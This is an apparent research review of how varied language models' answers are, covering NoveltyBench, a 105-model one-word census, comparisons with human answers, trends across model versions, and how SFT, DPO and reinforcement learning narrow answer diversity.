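A user who asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet the same question ten times would typically have received fewer than two useful alternatives. When the researchers asked GPT-4o for the best car to buy in 2023, all five replies they printed recommended the Toyota RAV4 Hybrid. When asked to name a winner of the Fields Medal, a prize in mathematics, the model chose Maryam Mirzakhani four times out of five.

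Small models often gave more varied answers than larger ones in the same family. Google's Gemma 2 models scored 5.66, 3.25 and 3.03 at 2 billion, 9 billion and 27 billion parameters. Meta's Llama models fit this pattern less well, since the 405-billion-parameter version scored 3.20 and the 70-billion one 2.49. OpenAI's larger GPT-4o also scored higher than GPT-4o mini, at 2.88 compared with 2.65. Llama 3.2 1B gave the most varied answers of all, but its utility was lower than GPT-4o's because its answers were worse.

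Every count of different answers on the NoveltyBench website is exactly 1.00 higher than in the latest version of the paper, so GPT-4o mini has 3.65 instead of 2.65. The paper's figure appears to be correct, because contributors to Inspect Evals, a collection of AI tests on a UK government site, got 2.62 when they reran the benchmark on GPT-4o mini in December 2025.

The newest entries on the website date from March 2025, so these scores are for models that are now several generations old. *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?* (2026) includes a later table of creativity benchmarks, but the table has no NoveltyBench score for Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Opus 4.6 or Gemini 2.5 Pro.

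### One-word answers from 105 models

The One-Word Census covers much newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Parikh found that in 28 of the 96 categories, a single answer made up at least 80% of the answers from all the models. In the typical category, the most common answer made up 58%. Gemstones had one of the most even distributions, with diamond at 30%, sapphire at 27%, ruby at 21% and emerald at 14%, but those four stones still made up 92% of the answers.

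Parikh found that word frequency does not explain which answer models give most often. "Serendipity", their most common answer when asked to pick any word, is rare in ordinary English.

The 87 models from major labs were at least as concentrated as the full panel of 105, so small or unusual models do not cause the concentration. The most unusual answers tended to come from models with light post-training and models tuned to play characters. The table shows a few examples, and its last column is derived from Parikh's self-distinctness scores.

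| Model | Average surprisal (bits) | Answers that differ from the panel's favourite | Different answers in eight tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 5.30 | 73% | 5.0 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 3.23 | 55% | 3.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 1.98 | 43% | 1.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.41 | 35% | 1.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1.35 | 31% | 1.4 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1.20 | 30% | 1.6 |
| Grok 4.7 | 1.20 | 27% | 1.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.00 | 21% | 1.2 |

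Most of these models often repeat their own answers and give the same answers as each other. GPT-6 Astra averaged fewer than two different answers in eight tries, and about two-thirds of its answers matched the panel's most common answer. Claude Sonnet 5.5 repeated answers about as much, but they matched the panel's most common answer less often. The gap in scores between Phi-4 and the large commercial assistants is far bigger than the uncertainty in the scores.

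When models don't give the most common answer, they often give the same alternative, a pattern Parikh calls the runner-up consensus. Of the answers to "Name an inventor" other than "Edison", 95% were "Tesla". Mustard made up 91% of the condiments other than ketchup, and broccoli made up 83% of the vegetables other than carrot.

Some models depart further from the consensus than others. Parikh took each model's distinct answers, excluding the panel's most common ones, and checked how many were the panel's second or third most common. The share was 82% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 18% for Phi-4. A user who switches between mainstream assistants to avoid the most common answer will therefore often get the second or third most common one.

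Models from the same family resemble each other somewhat more than this general pattern predicts. Parikh matched each model with the one that shared the most of its less common answers, giving rarer answers more weight. Of the 93 models with relatives in the panel, 56 matched with a relative, compared with about 43 in simulations that preserved how common each answer was but replaced the word itself. Switching to another developer's model should therefore bring slightly more variety than switching to a model from the same family.

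### Comparisons with people

Zhang and colleagues collected answers to their 100 handwritten prompts from eight people at their own institution. Even this small group of similar people gave more varied answers than most of the models. Asked for the best car to buy in 2023, the eight named eight different cars, and they named seven different winners of the Fields Medal.

People were not perfectly random, however. When asked to roll an imaginary 20-sided die, none of the eight answered below 7. The five rolls printed for GPT-4o were all between 13 and 17.

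This comparison uses repeated answers from one model but a single answer from each of several people. Zhang and colleagues point out that one person would probably recommend the same car every time, and that answers vary only across a population. Whether a model should answer like one consistent person or a varied group depends on its use. The fairest way to test whether models are more alike than people are is to compare many models with many people.

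Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, gave three standard creativity tests to 22 models and to 114 people recruited online. They removed 12 people who might have been bots, which left 102. The Alternative Uses Test asks for creative uses for an everyday object, such as a fork or a pair of pants. Forward Flow gives participants a starting word, such as "candle", and asks for a chain of up to 20 words, each of which follows in their mind from the one before. The Divergent Association Task asks for ten nouns that are as unrelated as possible.

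To compare two participants, the researchers turned each one's list of answers into a single embedding and measured the distance between the two embeddings. Models from one developer may resemble each other for reasons such as shared training data, so the statistical tests used only seven models, each from a different developer. Individual models did as well as people or better on originality, but the models' answers were much more alike than people's. Asking the models to be more creative reduced this gap only slightly.

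Unlike *Artificial Hivemind*, this study includes human answers to the same prompts. A shared writing style is also less likely to raise the similarity scores of word lists than those of essays. However, the seven models form only 21 pairs for each prompt, and all seven date from 2024. The tests also measure lists of words and ideas, so the result may not apply to stories or advice.

Parikh made a similar comparison with newer models and without embeddings. In 2004, James Van Overschelde and colleagues published lists of the answers American students gave when asked for members of a category, such as fruits or trees. Parikh used each student's first answer in the 20 categories that also appear in the Census. For 14 categories with full data on the human answers, Parikh also gave each model one vote, its most frequent answer, because each student counts only once.

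| Measure | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of the most common answer, 20 categories | 69% | 36% |
| Average number of answers with a share above 5%, 20 categories | 2.8 | 4.8 |
| Share of the most common answer with one vote per model, 14 categories | 75% | 34% |
| Effective number of answers with one vote per model, 14 categories | 2.2 | 8.9 |

Models were more concentrated than people in 18 of the 20 categories. When asked for a tree, 31% of the students gave "oak" first, while 95% of the models' answers were "oak". The two exceptions were occupations and countries. For occupations, "doctor" was the most common answer in both groups, with almost the same share. For countries, two-thirds of the students named the United States, their own country, while models named it twice in 820 answers and spread their choices across Japan, France and Canada.

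With one vote per model, the models' top answer matched the people's in only 5 of the 14 categories, so models do not simply exaggerate the most popular human choice. Some common human answers were almost absent from the models' answers. When asked for a fruit, 14% of students named an orange, but the models did so in only 3 of 828 answers. Still, 92% of the models' choices were answers that at least one student had given. For one-word answers, this is evidence against the idea that models merely reproduce human habits, but it can't settle the question for the river metaphor.

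The student data come from a narrow group, American students around 2004. A broader population would probably have given more varied answers, which would make the gap larger. The students also listed as many examples as they could, while the models had to give just one word. Many of the shared categories have an obvious favourite, which is why the models average 69% on them, compared with 58% for a typical Census category.

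Small differences in wording also matter. When Parikh asked models for "a gemstone", 30% of the answers were "diamond", but the share rose to 88% with the students' wording, "a precious stone". For the six categories where the wording differed, Parikh therefore used results from 44 models that had received the students' exact wording. Finally, the models are less independent of each other than the students were. The panel includes 16 GPT models, for instance, so the 105 votes represent far fewer than 105 separate sources.

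## Do newer versions give a narrower range of answers?

In most major model families, newer models give one-word answers that resemble other models' answers more closely than older models' answers did. There is much less evidence that each new version gives a narrower range of answers than the one before, and on factual topics newer models in several families mention a wider range of facts. Three large studies compare models by release date, and their results appear to conflict largely because the studies measure different things.

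### One-word answers, release by release

The One-Word Census covers old and new models from the same companies, so Parikh could follow each lineage from release to release. The analysis includes 58 models in six lineages: GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Qwen and DeepSeek. The main score, surprisal, is lower when a model's answers are more common among the other models.

Surprisal fell in four of the lineages. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 2.06 bits and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 1.24, so the newer model's answers were on average about 1.8 times as common among other models. Grok's score fell from 1.82 bits in version 4.20 to 1.17 in version 4.5 and then levelled off. Gemini's and Qwen's scores also fell, while DeepSeek's went up and down with no clear trend.

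Claude's scores also fell, then partly recovered. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 1.00 bits, the lowest in the panel. Opus 5 later scored 1.67 and Sonnet 5.5 1.98, but Opus 5.5 fell back to 1.35.

The table groups releases by product tier and lineage. With eight runs, the lowest possible score in its last column is 12.5%.

| Lineage and tier | Release | Average surprisal (bits) | Different answers as a share of runs |
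|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.06 | 33% |
| | GPT-4 Turbo | 1.70 | 22% |
| | GPT-4o | 1.63 | 27% |
| | GPT-5 | 1.47 | 22% |
| | GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.94 | 23% |
| | GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.24 | 21% |
| Claude Opus | Opus 4.1 | 1.32 | 18% |
| | Opus 4.5 | 1.00 | 15% |
| | Opus 5 | 1.67 | 20% |
| | Opus 5.5 | 1.35 | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet | Sonnet 4.5 | 1.35 | 17% |
| | Sonnet 5 | 1.19 | 18% |
| | Sonnet 5.5 | 1.98 | 19% |
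| Gemini Pro | 2.5 Pro | 2.11 | 28% |
| | 3.1 Pro | 1.34 | 21% |
| Gemini Flash | 2.5 Flash | 1.63 | 24% |
| | 3.8 Flash | 1.20 | 20% |
| Grok | 4.20 | 1.82 | 23% |
| | 4.7 | 1.20 | 22% |
| Qwen, largest models | Qwen 2.5 72B | 1.98 | 29% |
| | Qwen 3.8 2.4T | 1.20 | 20% |

A model's own variety and its surprisal often change separately. GPT's own variety dropped from 33% to 22% between GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo, and every later GPT model in the panel scored between 20% and 27%. Surprisal kept falling after GPT-4 Turbo, from 1.70 bits to 1.24. Recent GPT releases therefore repeat themselves about as much as GPT-4 Turbo did, but the answers they repeat more often match those of other models. Grok's surprisal also fell sharply, while its own variety barely changed.

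Claude's reversal came mostly from a change in its most common answers and only slightly from greater variety. Sonnet 5.5 has almost twice the surprisal of Opus 4.5, but it gives about 1.5 different answers in eight tries, compared with 1.2. Someone who asks Sonnet 5.5 the same question twice will usually get the same answer, though that answer is less likely than Opus 4.5's to match what other assistants say.

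Claude 3 Haiku, the oldest Claude model in the panel, had a much higher variety score, at 52%, but that score isn't comparable with the others. The model answered only 31 of the 96 prompts and, judging by the number of missing replies in the dataset, answered each of those four times instead of eight, which raises the lowest possible score to 25%.

NoveltyBench also measures each model's own range, but it has few comparisons between versions, and their results are mixed. Zhang and colleagues report that the number of different answers in ten rose from 1.85 for Gemini 1.5 Pro to 2.25 for Gemini 2.0 Pro. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored lower than the earlier Claude 3 Opus, but the two models belong to different tiers.

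### How firm is the trend?

Parikh tested for an overall trend by correlating surprisal with release order, after removing the differences in average score between lineages. Otherwise, a false trend could appear if the newest models happened to come from the companies whose models give the most conformist answers. The correlation was −0.27, where −1 would mean that every release scored lower than the one before. When Parikh shuffled the release order within each lineage 20,000 times, about 4% of the shuffles gave a correlation at least as strong.

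However, lineages mix large and small models. The Gemini lineage starts with 2.5 Pro, a flagship, and ends with 3.8 Flash, a smaller and faster model. When Parikh compared flagships only with flagships and small models only with small models, the correlation weakened to −0.12 and was not statistically significant (p = 0.42).

Much of that weakening comes from Claude. Within tiers, scores still fell for GPT, Grok, Gemini Flash and Qwen's flagships, but they rose for Claude's flagships. Without Claude, the correlation within tiers is −0.40 (p = 0.014). This result is only suggestive, because Parikh decided to exclude Claude after seeing the data. Parikh concludes that four lineages became more conformist, that Claude reversed, and that there is no general law.

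An old model might also look unusual only because most of the panel is new. Parikh checked this by scoring every model against groups with equal numbers of models from three release eras. The ranking hardly changed (its correlation with the original was 0.986), so the age of the comparison group doesn't explain why GPT-3.5 Turbo scores higher than its successors.

Variety fell most on prompts that already had a dominant answer, such as "Name a tree". Where one answer made up at least 80% of the total, the average fell from 1.04 bits for the oldest model in each lineage to 0.48 for the newest. Where the most common answer had a share of 40% or less, it fell from 2.90 to 2.51.

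A model's release date is a poor predictor of its range of answers. GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Terra came out on the same day, but Parikh measured 1.60 bits for one and 1.99 for the other. That gap is almost half as large as the drop from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-6.1 Sol.

### Similarity between companies' models

Patel, Crossman and colleagues (*Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, 2026) looked for a trend in longer answers. They tested 68 models from 12 companies, released from March 2023 to July 2026. Each model answered 100 real queries from the Infinity-Chat dataset and ten prompts asking for unusual uses for everyday objects, such as a shoe or a hammer.

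The models came out in 27 different months, which the researchers grouped into nine periods of three release months each. Within each period, they paired models from different companies and calculated the embedding distance between the two models' answers to the same prompt. They then averaged the distances for each pair and fitted a straight line through the nine periods.

| Prompts | Distance in the earliest period | Distance in the latest period | Change per period on the fitted line |
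|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual uses for objects | about 0.50 | below 0.40 | −0.01385 |
| Real queries | about 0.34 | just above 0.32 | −0.00167 |

Answers from different companies' models became more similar on both sets of prompts. On real queries, the fitted distance between answers falls by about 0.013 over the whole period, or 4% of the starting distance, mostly from 2025 onwards. On unusual uses, the fall is about eight times as large.

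Companies with many models could dominate this analysis. Patel and colleagues therefore repeated it 1,000 times, each time picking one model per company at random in each period. The line sloped downwards every time, so the result doesn't depend on which model represents each company. It may still depend on the few models from the earliest periods, which have the most influence on the line.

Some of the apparent convergence in the larger result, on unusual uses, could come from list length, if newer models write longer lists. The researchers turned each model's whole list of uses into one embedding, and long lists can look more alike than short ones even when the individual ideas are no more similar. Suppose the embedding of a list is roughly the average of its items, and any two uses for a shoe have a similarity of 0.3. Two lists of five uses would then have a similarity of 0.68, and two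 lists of ten would have a similarity of 0.81. Patel and colleagues list response length and model size among the checks still to be done.

Each model also answered each prompt only once, so the study can't show whether any model's range narrowed. Narrower ranges could have caused the convergence. For example, if two models each compare time to a river in half of their answers, both will do so in 25% of paired answers. If each makes the comparison in 90% of its answers, both will do so in 81% of pairs. But the models' answers could also have converged without either model becoming more repetitive, as Grok's one-word answers did.

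Patel and colleagues suggest that models are becoming less creative, but their data on similarity between models don't show how original each answer is. Hanel (2025), in *Has the Creativity of Large-Language Models peaked?*, looked at originality more directly and found no improvement over the preceding 18 to 24 months. Only 0.28% of the models' responses reached the level of the most creative 10% of people. The same model's answers to the same prompt could also range from below average to original. Creative quality may therefore have stalled by early 2025, but these results don't show that it declined.

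### Facts about the same topic

Wright and colleagues found the opposite trend. They asked 27 models about 155 topics, including the Berlin Wall, K-pop and nuclear weapons. To imitate a variety of users, they put each topic into 200 request templates taken from real conversations with ChatGPT. The answers contained about 70 million claims. The researchers measured the range of answers as the effective number of different claims per topic.

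The score rose over time in three of the four model families: Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma and OpenAI's GPT. Qwen stayed roughly level. Among the largest Llama models, however, diversity fell from version to version. The biggest increases came with Gemma 3 and GPT-5 in 2025. GPT-5's effective number of claims was more than five times that of GPT-4o.

The OpenAI trend depends on only three models, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-5, so one unusually diverse release has a large effect on it. The trends for Llama and Gemma have broader support because Wright and colleagues compared successive versions of roughly the same size.

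Even the most diverse model, GPT-5, gave a narrower range of claims than a web search. The researchers collected up to 40 pages of Google results per topic, using just the topic's name as the search term. These pages had an effective number of 3,110 claims, compared with 2,621 for GPT-5, which is 15.7% lower. The paper gives the gap as 18.6% because it divides the difference by GPT-5's score instead of the search score. The true gap is probably larger, because the sample of web pages captured a smaller share of the available claims than the models' samples did.

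Models also gave more diverse answers when they had access to web pages. In a second test, Wright and colleagues added passages from the search results to each prompt, which raised the average effective number of claims from about 940 to almost 1,600. An assistant that searches the web may therefore give more varied information than an older one for reasons unrelated to its training. The gains were larger for topics from the United States than for those from many other countries. The researchers warn that the benefit could disappear if text written by models fills the web.

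### Does model size explain the difference?

Wright and colleagues found that larger models gave a narrower range of answers, so growth in model size could look like an effect of version. Without search results, medium-sized models averaged about 910 effective claims. Small models, mostly those with up to 8 billion parameters, averaged about 219 more, while models with 27 billion or more averaged about 186 fewer. The researchers suggest that larger models memorise more of their training text and so put more of their probability on the most likely claims, but they didn't test this explanation.

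NoveltyBench mostly shows the same pattern, with exceptions such as the largest Llama model. Cohere's Command R models fit it only partly. The smallest gave 3.58 different answers in ten, the middle one gave 2.68, and the largest gave 2.79.

The Census includes several sets of models of the same generation but different sizes, so size can be studied separately from version. The figures come from Parikh's full list of scores.

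| Generation | Parameters (billions) | Average surprisal (bits) | Different answers as a share of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI gpt-oss | 20 | 1.88 | 32% |
| | 120 | 1.32 | 21% |
| Nvidia Nemotron 3 | 30 | 2.09 | 35% |
| | 120 | 1.38 | 26% |
| | 550 | 1.25 | 21% |
| Alibaba Qwen 3.5 | 9 | 1.45 | 24% |
| | 27 | 1.28 | 21% |
| | 122 | 1.35 | 22% |
| IBM Granite 4.2 | 8 | 1.72 | 26% |
| | 30 | 1.69 | 27% |

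In gpt-oss and Nemotron 3, the larger models were clearly more repetitive and closer to the consensus. Size made little difference in Qwen 3.5 and Granite 4.2. The two gpt-oss models differ by 0.56 bits, about two-thirds of the fall from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-6.1 Sol. Comparing a small old model with a large new one could therefore make an effect of size look like a substantial difference between versions.

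The effect of size also depends on the kind of diversity. Guo and colleagues had Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters write stories from many prompts. Larger models used a more varied vocabulary. Variety in meaning stayed level, while variety in sentence structure peaked at 7 billion parameters. Each model wrote only one story per prompt, so these results measure variety across all of its stories, not how much its answers to the same prompt vary.

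Model size can't fully explain why studies disagree about newer versions. Wright and colleagues still found increases in the range of answers when they compared models of similar size, and Parikh still found declines within the tiers of four model lineages.

### Vocabulary and grammar

Studies of vocabulary can make newer models seem more varied in general. Kendro, Maloney and Jarvis (2025), in *Do LLMs produce texts with "human-like" lexical diversity?*, had four ChatGPT models write 30 essays each on whether broad knowledge is better than specialised knowledge, and 240 people answered the same question. To keep length from distorting the results, the researchers averaged the number of different words in every stretch of 50 consecutive words, counting forms such as "write" and "writes" as one word.

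| Writer | Average essay length (words) | Different words per 50 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 468 | 41.3 |
| GPT-4 | 543 | 41.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | 350 | 44.2 |
| o4-mini | 501 | 45.0 |
| Eight groups of people | 266 to 287 | 38.3 to 38.7 |

The two newest models repeated words least. GPT-4.5 also wrote the shortest essays of the four models, so writing more doesn't explain its richer vocabulary. All four models used more varied words than people did, and the newer models differed from people more than the older ones.

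These scores measure variety within a single essay. A model that wrote the same richly worded essay 30 times could score just as well. The scores also varied less among essays from any one model (a standard deviation of 0.6 to 0.8 words) than within the groups of people (1.6 to 2.1), which suggests some uniformity. The study by Kendro and colleagues is therefore not evidence that a newer model will give a wider range of answers to a user who asks the same question twice.

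*More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (Gude, Santos-Ríos and colleagues, 2026) found that the newer models it tested used a less varied mix of grammatical constructions and word classes than models from 2023. The researchers had models write the opening paragraphs of news stories from *New York Times* headlines. The 2023 models included LLaMA and Falcon, and the newer ones included Qwen 2.5, Llama 3.3 and GPT-4o. A computer grammar of English identified the constructions in each sentence and sorted words into classes by how they behave grammatically. Real *New York Times* paragraphs from 2023 and 2025 differed very little, so a change in news writing doesn't explain the result.

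The newer models also wrote far fewer short sentences. Sentences of up to 15 tokens made up only 1% to 4% of their output, compared with 35% to 39% for the older models. However, the older models were all base models, which continued the text, while the newer ones were assistants that received detailed instructions. Gude and colleagues therefore compared different kinds of model and different prompts, as well as different generations. Their results fit the idea that post-training narrows a model's style, but they can't show whether one assistant is narrower than the assistant it replaced.

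### Why the main studies disagree

The three main studies differ in almost every part of their design.

| | Parikh | Patel and colleagues | Wright and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models compared over time | 58 | 68 | 27 |
| Newest models | autumn 2026 | July 2026 | August 2025 |
| Task | one-word answers | unusual uses and real queries | informative writing about 155 topics |
| Answers per model | eight per prompt | one per prompt | one for each of 200 templates per topic |
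| Main quantity | similarity to all other models | similarity between companies' models | range of claims from one model |
| Change over time | more similar in four of six lineages | more similar, but only slightly on real queries | wider range in three of four families |

The studies' choice of models doesn't fully explain the conflict, because some models appear in more than one study. For example, two studies compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o and got different results, which can both be true. Wright and colleagues found that GPT-5 made a far wider range of claims than GPT-4o. In the Census, GPT-5 was slightly closer to the consensus and slightly more repetitive than GPT-4o.

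A prompt that asks for one word tests only a model's first choice, while a long answer can include many facts. In the data from Wright and colleagues, the most common claims about a topic were general, such as the definition of democracy. A newer model might always begin with that definition and then add details that older models left out, so its range of claims would grow even though its first choice became more predictable.

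Longer answers could produce this pattern. *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* links post-training to longer answers. *Beyond "AI Language"* (2026) reports that models from 2026 use markedly larger vocabularies than those from 2024, but that the rankings largely reflect output length. Wright and colleagues limited answers to 2,100 tokens and compared samples with equal coverage. Neither step makes the answers equally long, so a model that writes longer answers can still include more obscure facts. Comparing claims in answers of equal length would show how much of the increase remains.

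The trend also depends on how diversity is measured. When Wright and colleagues rescored their original answers using average embedding similarity, the method from *Artificial Hivemind*, most of the upward trend disappeared, as did the effects of model size and search results. GPT-5 still scored as more diverse than GPT-4o. Embeddings combine topic, style and meaning in one score, so they can miss an increase in the number of specific facts.

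Changing the measure doesn't reverse the result, though. The embedding scores showed little change for most models, while Patel and colleagues found growing similarity. The remaining difference could arise because Wright and colleagues compared answers from the same model, and Patel and colleagues compared answers from different companies' models.

The studies also cover different periods and companies. Wright and colleagues tested no model newer than GPT-5 and none from the Claude, Gemini or Grok families. Most of the convergence that Patel and colleagues found on real queries dates from 2025 onwards, so Wright and colleagues could have missed much of it. The results conflict less for Qwen, which all three studies include. Its one-word answers moved towards the consensus and became more repetitive, and its range of factual claims didn't grow.

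### Settings that change between versions

Newer versions often have different default settings, and the effects of those settings can be mistaken for effects of training. Many recent models reason step by step before they answer, while older ones such as GPT-3.5 Turbo can't. Among the 25 models that Parikh also tested with reasoning off, average surprisal was 0.56 bits lower with the default settings than with reasoning off, and 22 of the 25 gave more conventional answers by default.

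That difference is large compared with the fall of 0.82 bits across the GPT lineage. Some of the decline between versions could therefore reflect the spread of reasoning rather than a change in which answers the models favour without it. Parikh's lineage results use the default settings, which most users keep, so they reflect the more conventional answers that people normally get. They can't show how much of the decline would remain if every model answered without reasoning.

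Temperature creates a similar problem. Every GPT model from GPT-5 onwards ignored Parikh's request for a temperature of 0, so outside researchers can't be sure they are comparing old and new GPT models under the same sampling conditions. This can't explain the drop in GPT's own variety between GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo, which came before GPT-5, but it makes small differences among later releases hard to interpret.

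The range of answers also depends on their format. Software often asks a model for structured output, such as labelled fields in JSON, so that another program can read the reply. *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models* (2026) reports that models give a narrower range of answers in such formats than in ordinary chat, and attributes most of this effect to post-training for the use of software tools. If companies increase this training with each release, a newer model could become more repetitive inside other software while its range in chat stays the same. Studies that test only chat would miss the change. Comparisons between versions are limited, however, because some older models can't produce all the formats.

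## At which stage of training does the range narrow?

In the open models that researchers have tested stage by stage, the largest drop in diversity usually comes during supervised fine-tuning (SFT), before any training on preferences. The size of the drop depends heavily on the example answers used in SFT, and preference training sometimes narrows the range just as much. Several experiments suggest that SFT mostly makes the base model's most common answers even more common.

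### How RLHF became the main suspect

Janus's post *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022) was an early argument that RLHF narrows a model's answers. It compared two OpenAI models, the base model davinci and text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. When Janus asked text-davinci-002 whether bugs are real, the model gave almost the same noncommittal reply every time, even at a temperature of 1. It often gave a single next token a probability above 99%.

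The same contrast appeared when Janus asked for a random integer between 0 and 100. The older model, davinci, spread its probability fairly evenly, with a slight preference for 42, while text-davinci-002 strongly favoured 97. Raising the temperature did not make text-davinci-002's replies about bugs usefully varied. They hardly changed at 1.4 and were nonsense by 1.9. When Janus rewrote the beginnings of some replies, the model often returned to the same ending, once word for word.

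The post's title originally ended with "due to RLHF", but Janus later learned that OpenAI had not used RLHF for text-davinci-002. According to a comment on Janus's correction, *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, OpenAI says it fine-tuned the model on answers that people wrote and on model answers that human raters scored 7 out of 7. It used RLHF for the next version, text-davinci-003. The most prominent example of collapse "due to RLHF" therefore came from a model trained with a form of SFT.

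RLHF could still have contributed indirectly. Another comment quotes Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, who said that the highly rated answers came from "a mix of previously trained models", with very few from base models, if any. OpenAI didn't specify how it had trained those earlier models, but if some had gone through RLHF, SFT on their answers could have passed on the effects of RLHF. *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, a reply to Janus, reported preliminary experiments in which text-davinci-002 collapsed more than RLHF models did, and RLHF models sometimes gave more varied outputs than base models.

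One of Janus's other examples did involve a reward learned from human feedback. OpenAI researchers trained a model to summarise online posts and deliberately pushed the training too far. Its summaries then followed one template and repeated the same misspellings, such as "postponees". The example shows that training against a learned reward can cause collapse in an extreme case, but not how much it contributes under normal conditions.

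Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues compared SFT and RLHF more systematically in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2023). They trained models to summarise texts and follow instructions, and tested them after SFT and after RLHF. The RLHF models performed better than the SFT models on unfamiliar inputs, but their outputs were less varied. Karouzos and colleagues note that variety fell both among repeated answers to one prompt and across answers to different prompts. The paper mainly compared RLHF with SFT, so it doesn't show how much diversity SFT had already removed from the base model.

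Karouzos and colleagues cite later studies that attribute the loss of range to different stages: DPO in story writing, the reward stage in creative tasks and SFT in reasoning. These studies used different models and training data, so their results could differ even if each was correct.

### Three routes from the same base model

The Olmo 3 family allows a more controlled comparison, because its developers published a version of the model after every training stage. Karouzos and colleagues tested 13 versions with 7 billion parameters on 15 tasks, including summaries, maths, computer code, stories and questions about contested values. They collected 16 answers to each prompt and measured the average embedding distance between them. For models that reason before answering, they compared only the final answers.

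The table shows how much of the base model's diversity remained after each stage, averaged over the tasks. The figures follow from the losses the researchers report.

| Route | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning line | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| Instruction line | 62% | 39% | 34% |
| Reinforcement learning applied directly to the base model | no SFT | no DPO | 93% |

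The reasoning line lost 62% of the base model's diversity at SFT and another 4% at DPO. The instruction line, which answers directly, lost 38% at SFT and 23% at DPO. Both ended up with about a third of the original diversity, but the instruction line lost more of it at DPO than the reasoning line did.

The training examples may explain part of this difference. For the reasoning line, the Olmo team used about 2.3 million worked solutions from only two models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The instruction line's 2.2 million examples came from a wider mix of sources, including several GPT models. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that the reasoning model learned a narrow way of responding because the answers from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 were so uniform. Its losses were especially large on questions about contested values (78%) and on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions (79%).

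However, the Olmo team started the instruction line from the reasoning line's SFT model rather than from the base model. The first round of SFT had already reduced diversity from 100% to 38%, and the second raised it to 62%. The method alone therefore does not determine whether the range narrows or widens.

The shared starting point also complicates the comparison. The two lines differ in their examples, but the instruction model had also gone through an extra round of training. Retraining a collapsed model may have different effects from training a fresh base model on the same examples.

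DPO may have had little effect on the reasoning line because SFT had already removed so much of its diversity. On three maths and code tasks, DPO slightly increased that line's diversity. Reinforcement learning added 4% in one line and removed 5% in the other, although the method was the same. It had a much larger effect on the instruction line on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, where it removed 37% of the base model's diversity. Some of that loss may reflect fewer mistakes, since these problems have only one correct result.

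The models that went straight from the base to reinforcement learning kept 93% of the original diversity on average. This is good evidence that rewards from automatic checks do not necessarily narrow the range of a model's answers. But these models kept their range in stories partly because their training had hardly changed how they write them. Five of the six had trained only on maths, code or following precise instructions, and an AI judge preferred their stories to the base model's only about half the time, compared with more than 97% for the finished reasoning and instruction models.

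Karouzos and colleagues also checked whether reasoning before answering narrows the range of final answers. They inserted an empty reasoning section into the reply so the reasoning models had to answer at once. Accuracy fell on hard tasks, but diversity did not recover, apart from small increases on stories and on instructions with strict formats. The researchers conclude that the narrowing comes from the models' trained weights.

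By contrast, most models in the One-Word Census became less conventional with reasoning off. The two results may differ because Parikh tested models whose developers offer both modes, while the Olmo reasoning models had not learned to answer without reasoning. The Census also measures the choice of a single word rather than the meaning of a long answer.

### One-word answers after each stage

Parikh gave the 96 Census prompts to published versions of several open models and collected 20 answers to each prompt. One of the models was Tülu 3, which the Allen Institute for AI built on Meta's Llama 3.1 base model. The last column of the table is calculated from Parikh's entropy figures.

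| Model | Stage | Average surprisal (bits) | Answers matching the panel's favourite | Effective number of answers in 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3.1 32B | Base | 5.88 | 23% | 9.1 |
| | SFT | 2.44 | 54% | 2.5 |
| | DPO | 2.18 | 58% | 2.2 |
| | Reinforcement learning | 2.15 | 57% | 2.1 |
| Olmo 3 7B | Base | 5.82 | 25% | 8.2 |
| | SFT | 3.74 | 37% | 3.7 |
| | DPO | 3.36 | 43% | 2.8 |
| | Reinforcement learning | 3.26 | 42% | 2.7 |
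| Tülu 3 8B | Base | 8.69 | 5% | 15.1 |
| | SFT | 5.62 | 22% | 7.6 |
| | DPO | 5.75 | 19% | 7.4 |
| | Reinforcement learning | 5.92 | 18% | 8.0 |

SFT produced 92% of the total fall in surprisal for the larger Olmo model and 81% for the smaller one. DPO narrowed the range of both models a little further, and reinforcement learning changed almost nothing. Tülu 3's answers moved slightly away from the panel's favourites after SFT.

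These figures exaggerate the effect of SFT on the model's preferences, because part of the improvement comes from the model learning to answer questions, which base models don't do reliably. If a base model continues "Name a tree" with something other than a tree, its surprisal goes up even if "oak" is its most likely tree. Scores also depend on how a model is run, so the figures are only comparable within each model. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, for example, scored 3.57 bits on Parikh's own equipment and 1.90 through OpenRouter.

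To separate preferences from the ability to answer, Parikh looked at the probabilities that each model gave to the panel's most common answers, about six per category. The base models already gave the highest probability to the panel's top answer in 56% to 68% of the categories, compared with 17% by chance. For the larger Olmo model, this figure was 68% both before and after SFT, but the preference became stronger, as the top answer's share of the probability among these answers rose from 44% to 58%.

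"Serendipity" fits this account less well. When Parikh asked the larger Olmo base model to pick a word, none of its 199 valid answers was "serendipity". After SFT, it was the model's most common answer, at 14%. Its share then fell to 7% after DPO and 2% after reinforcement learning.

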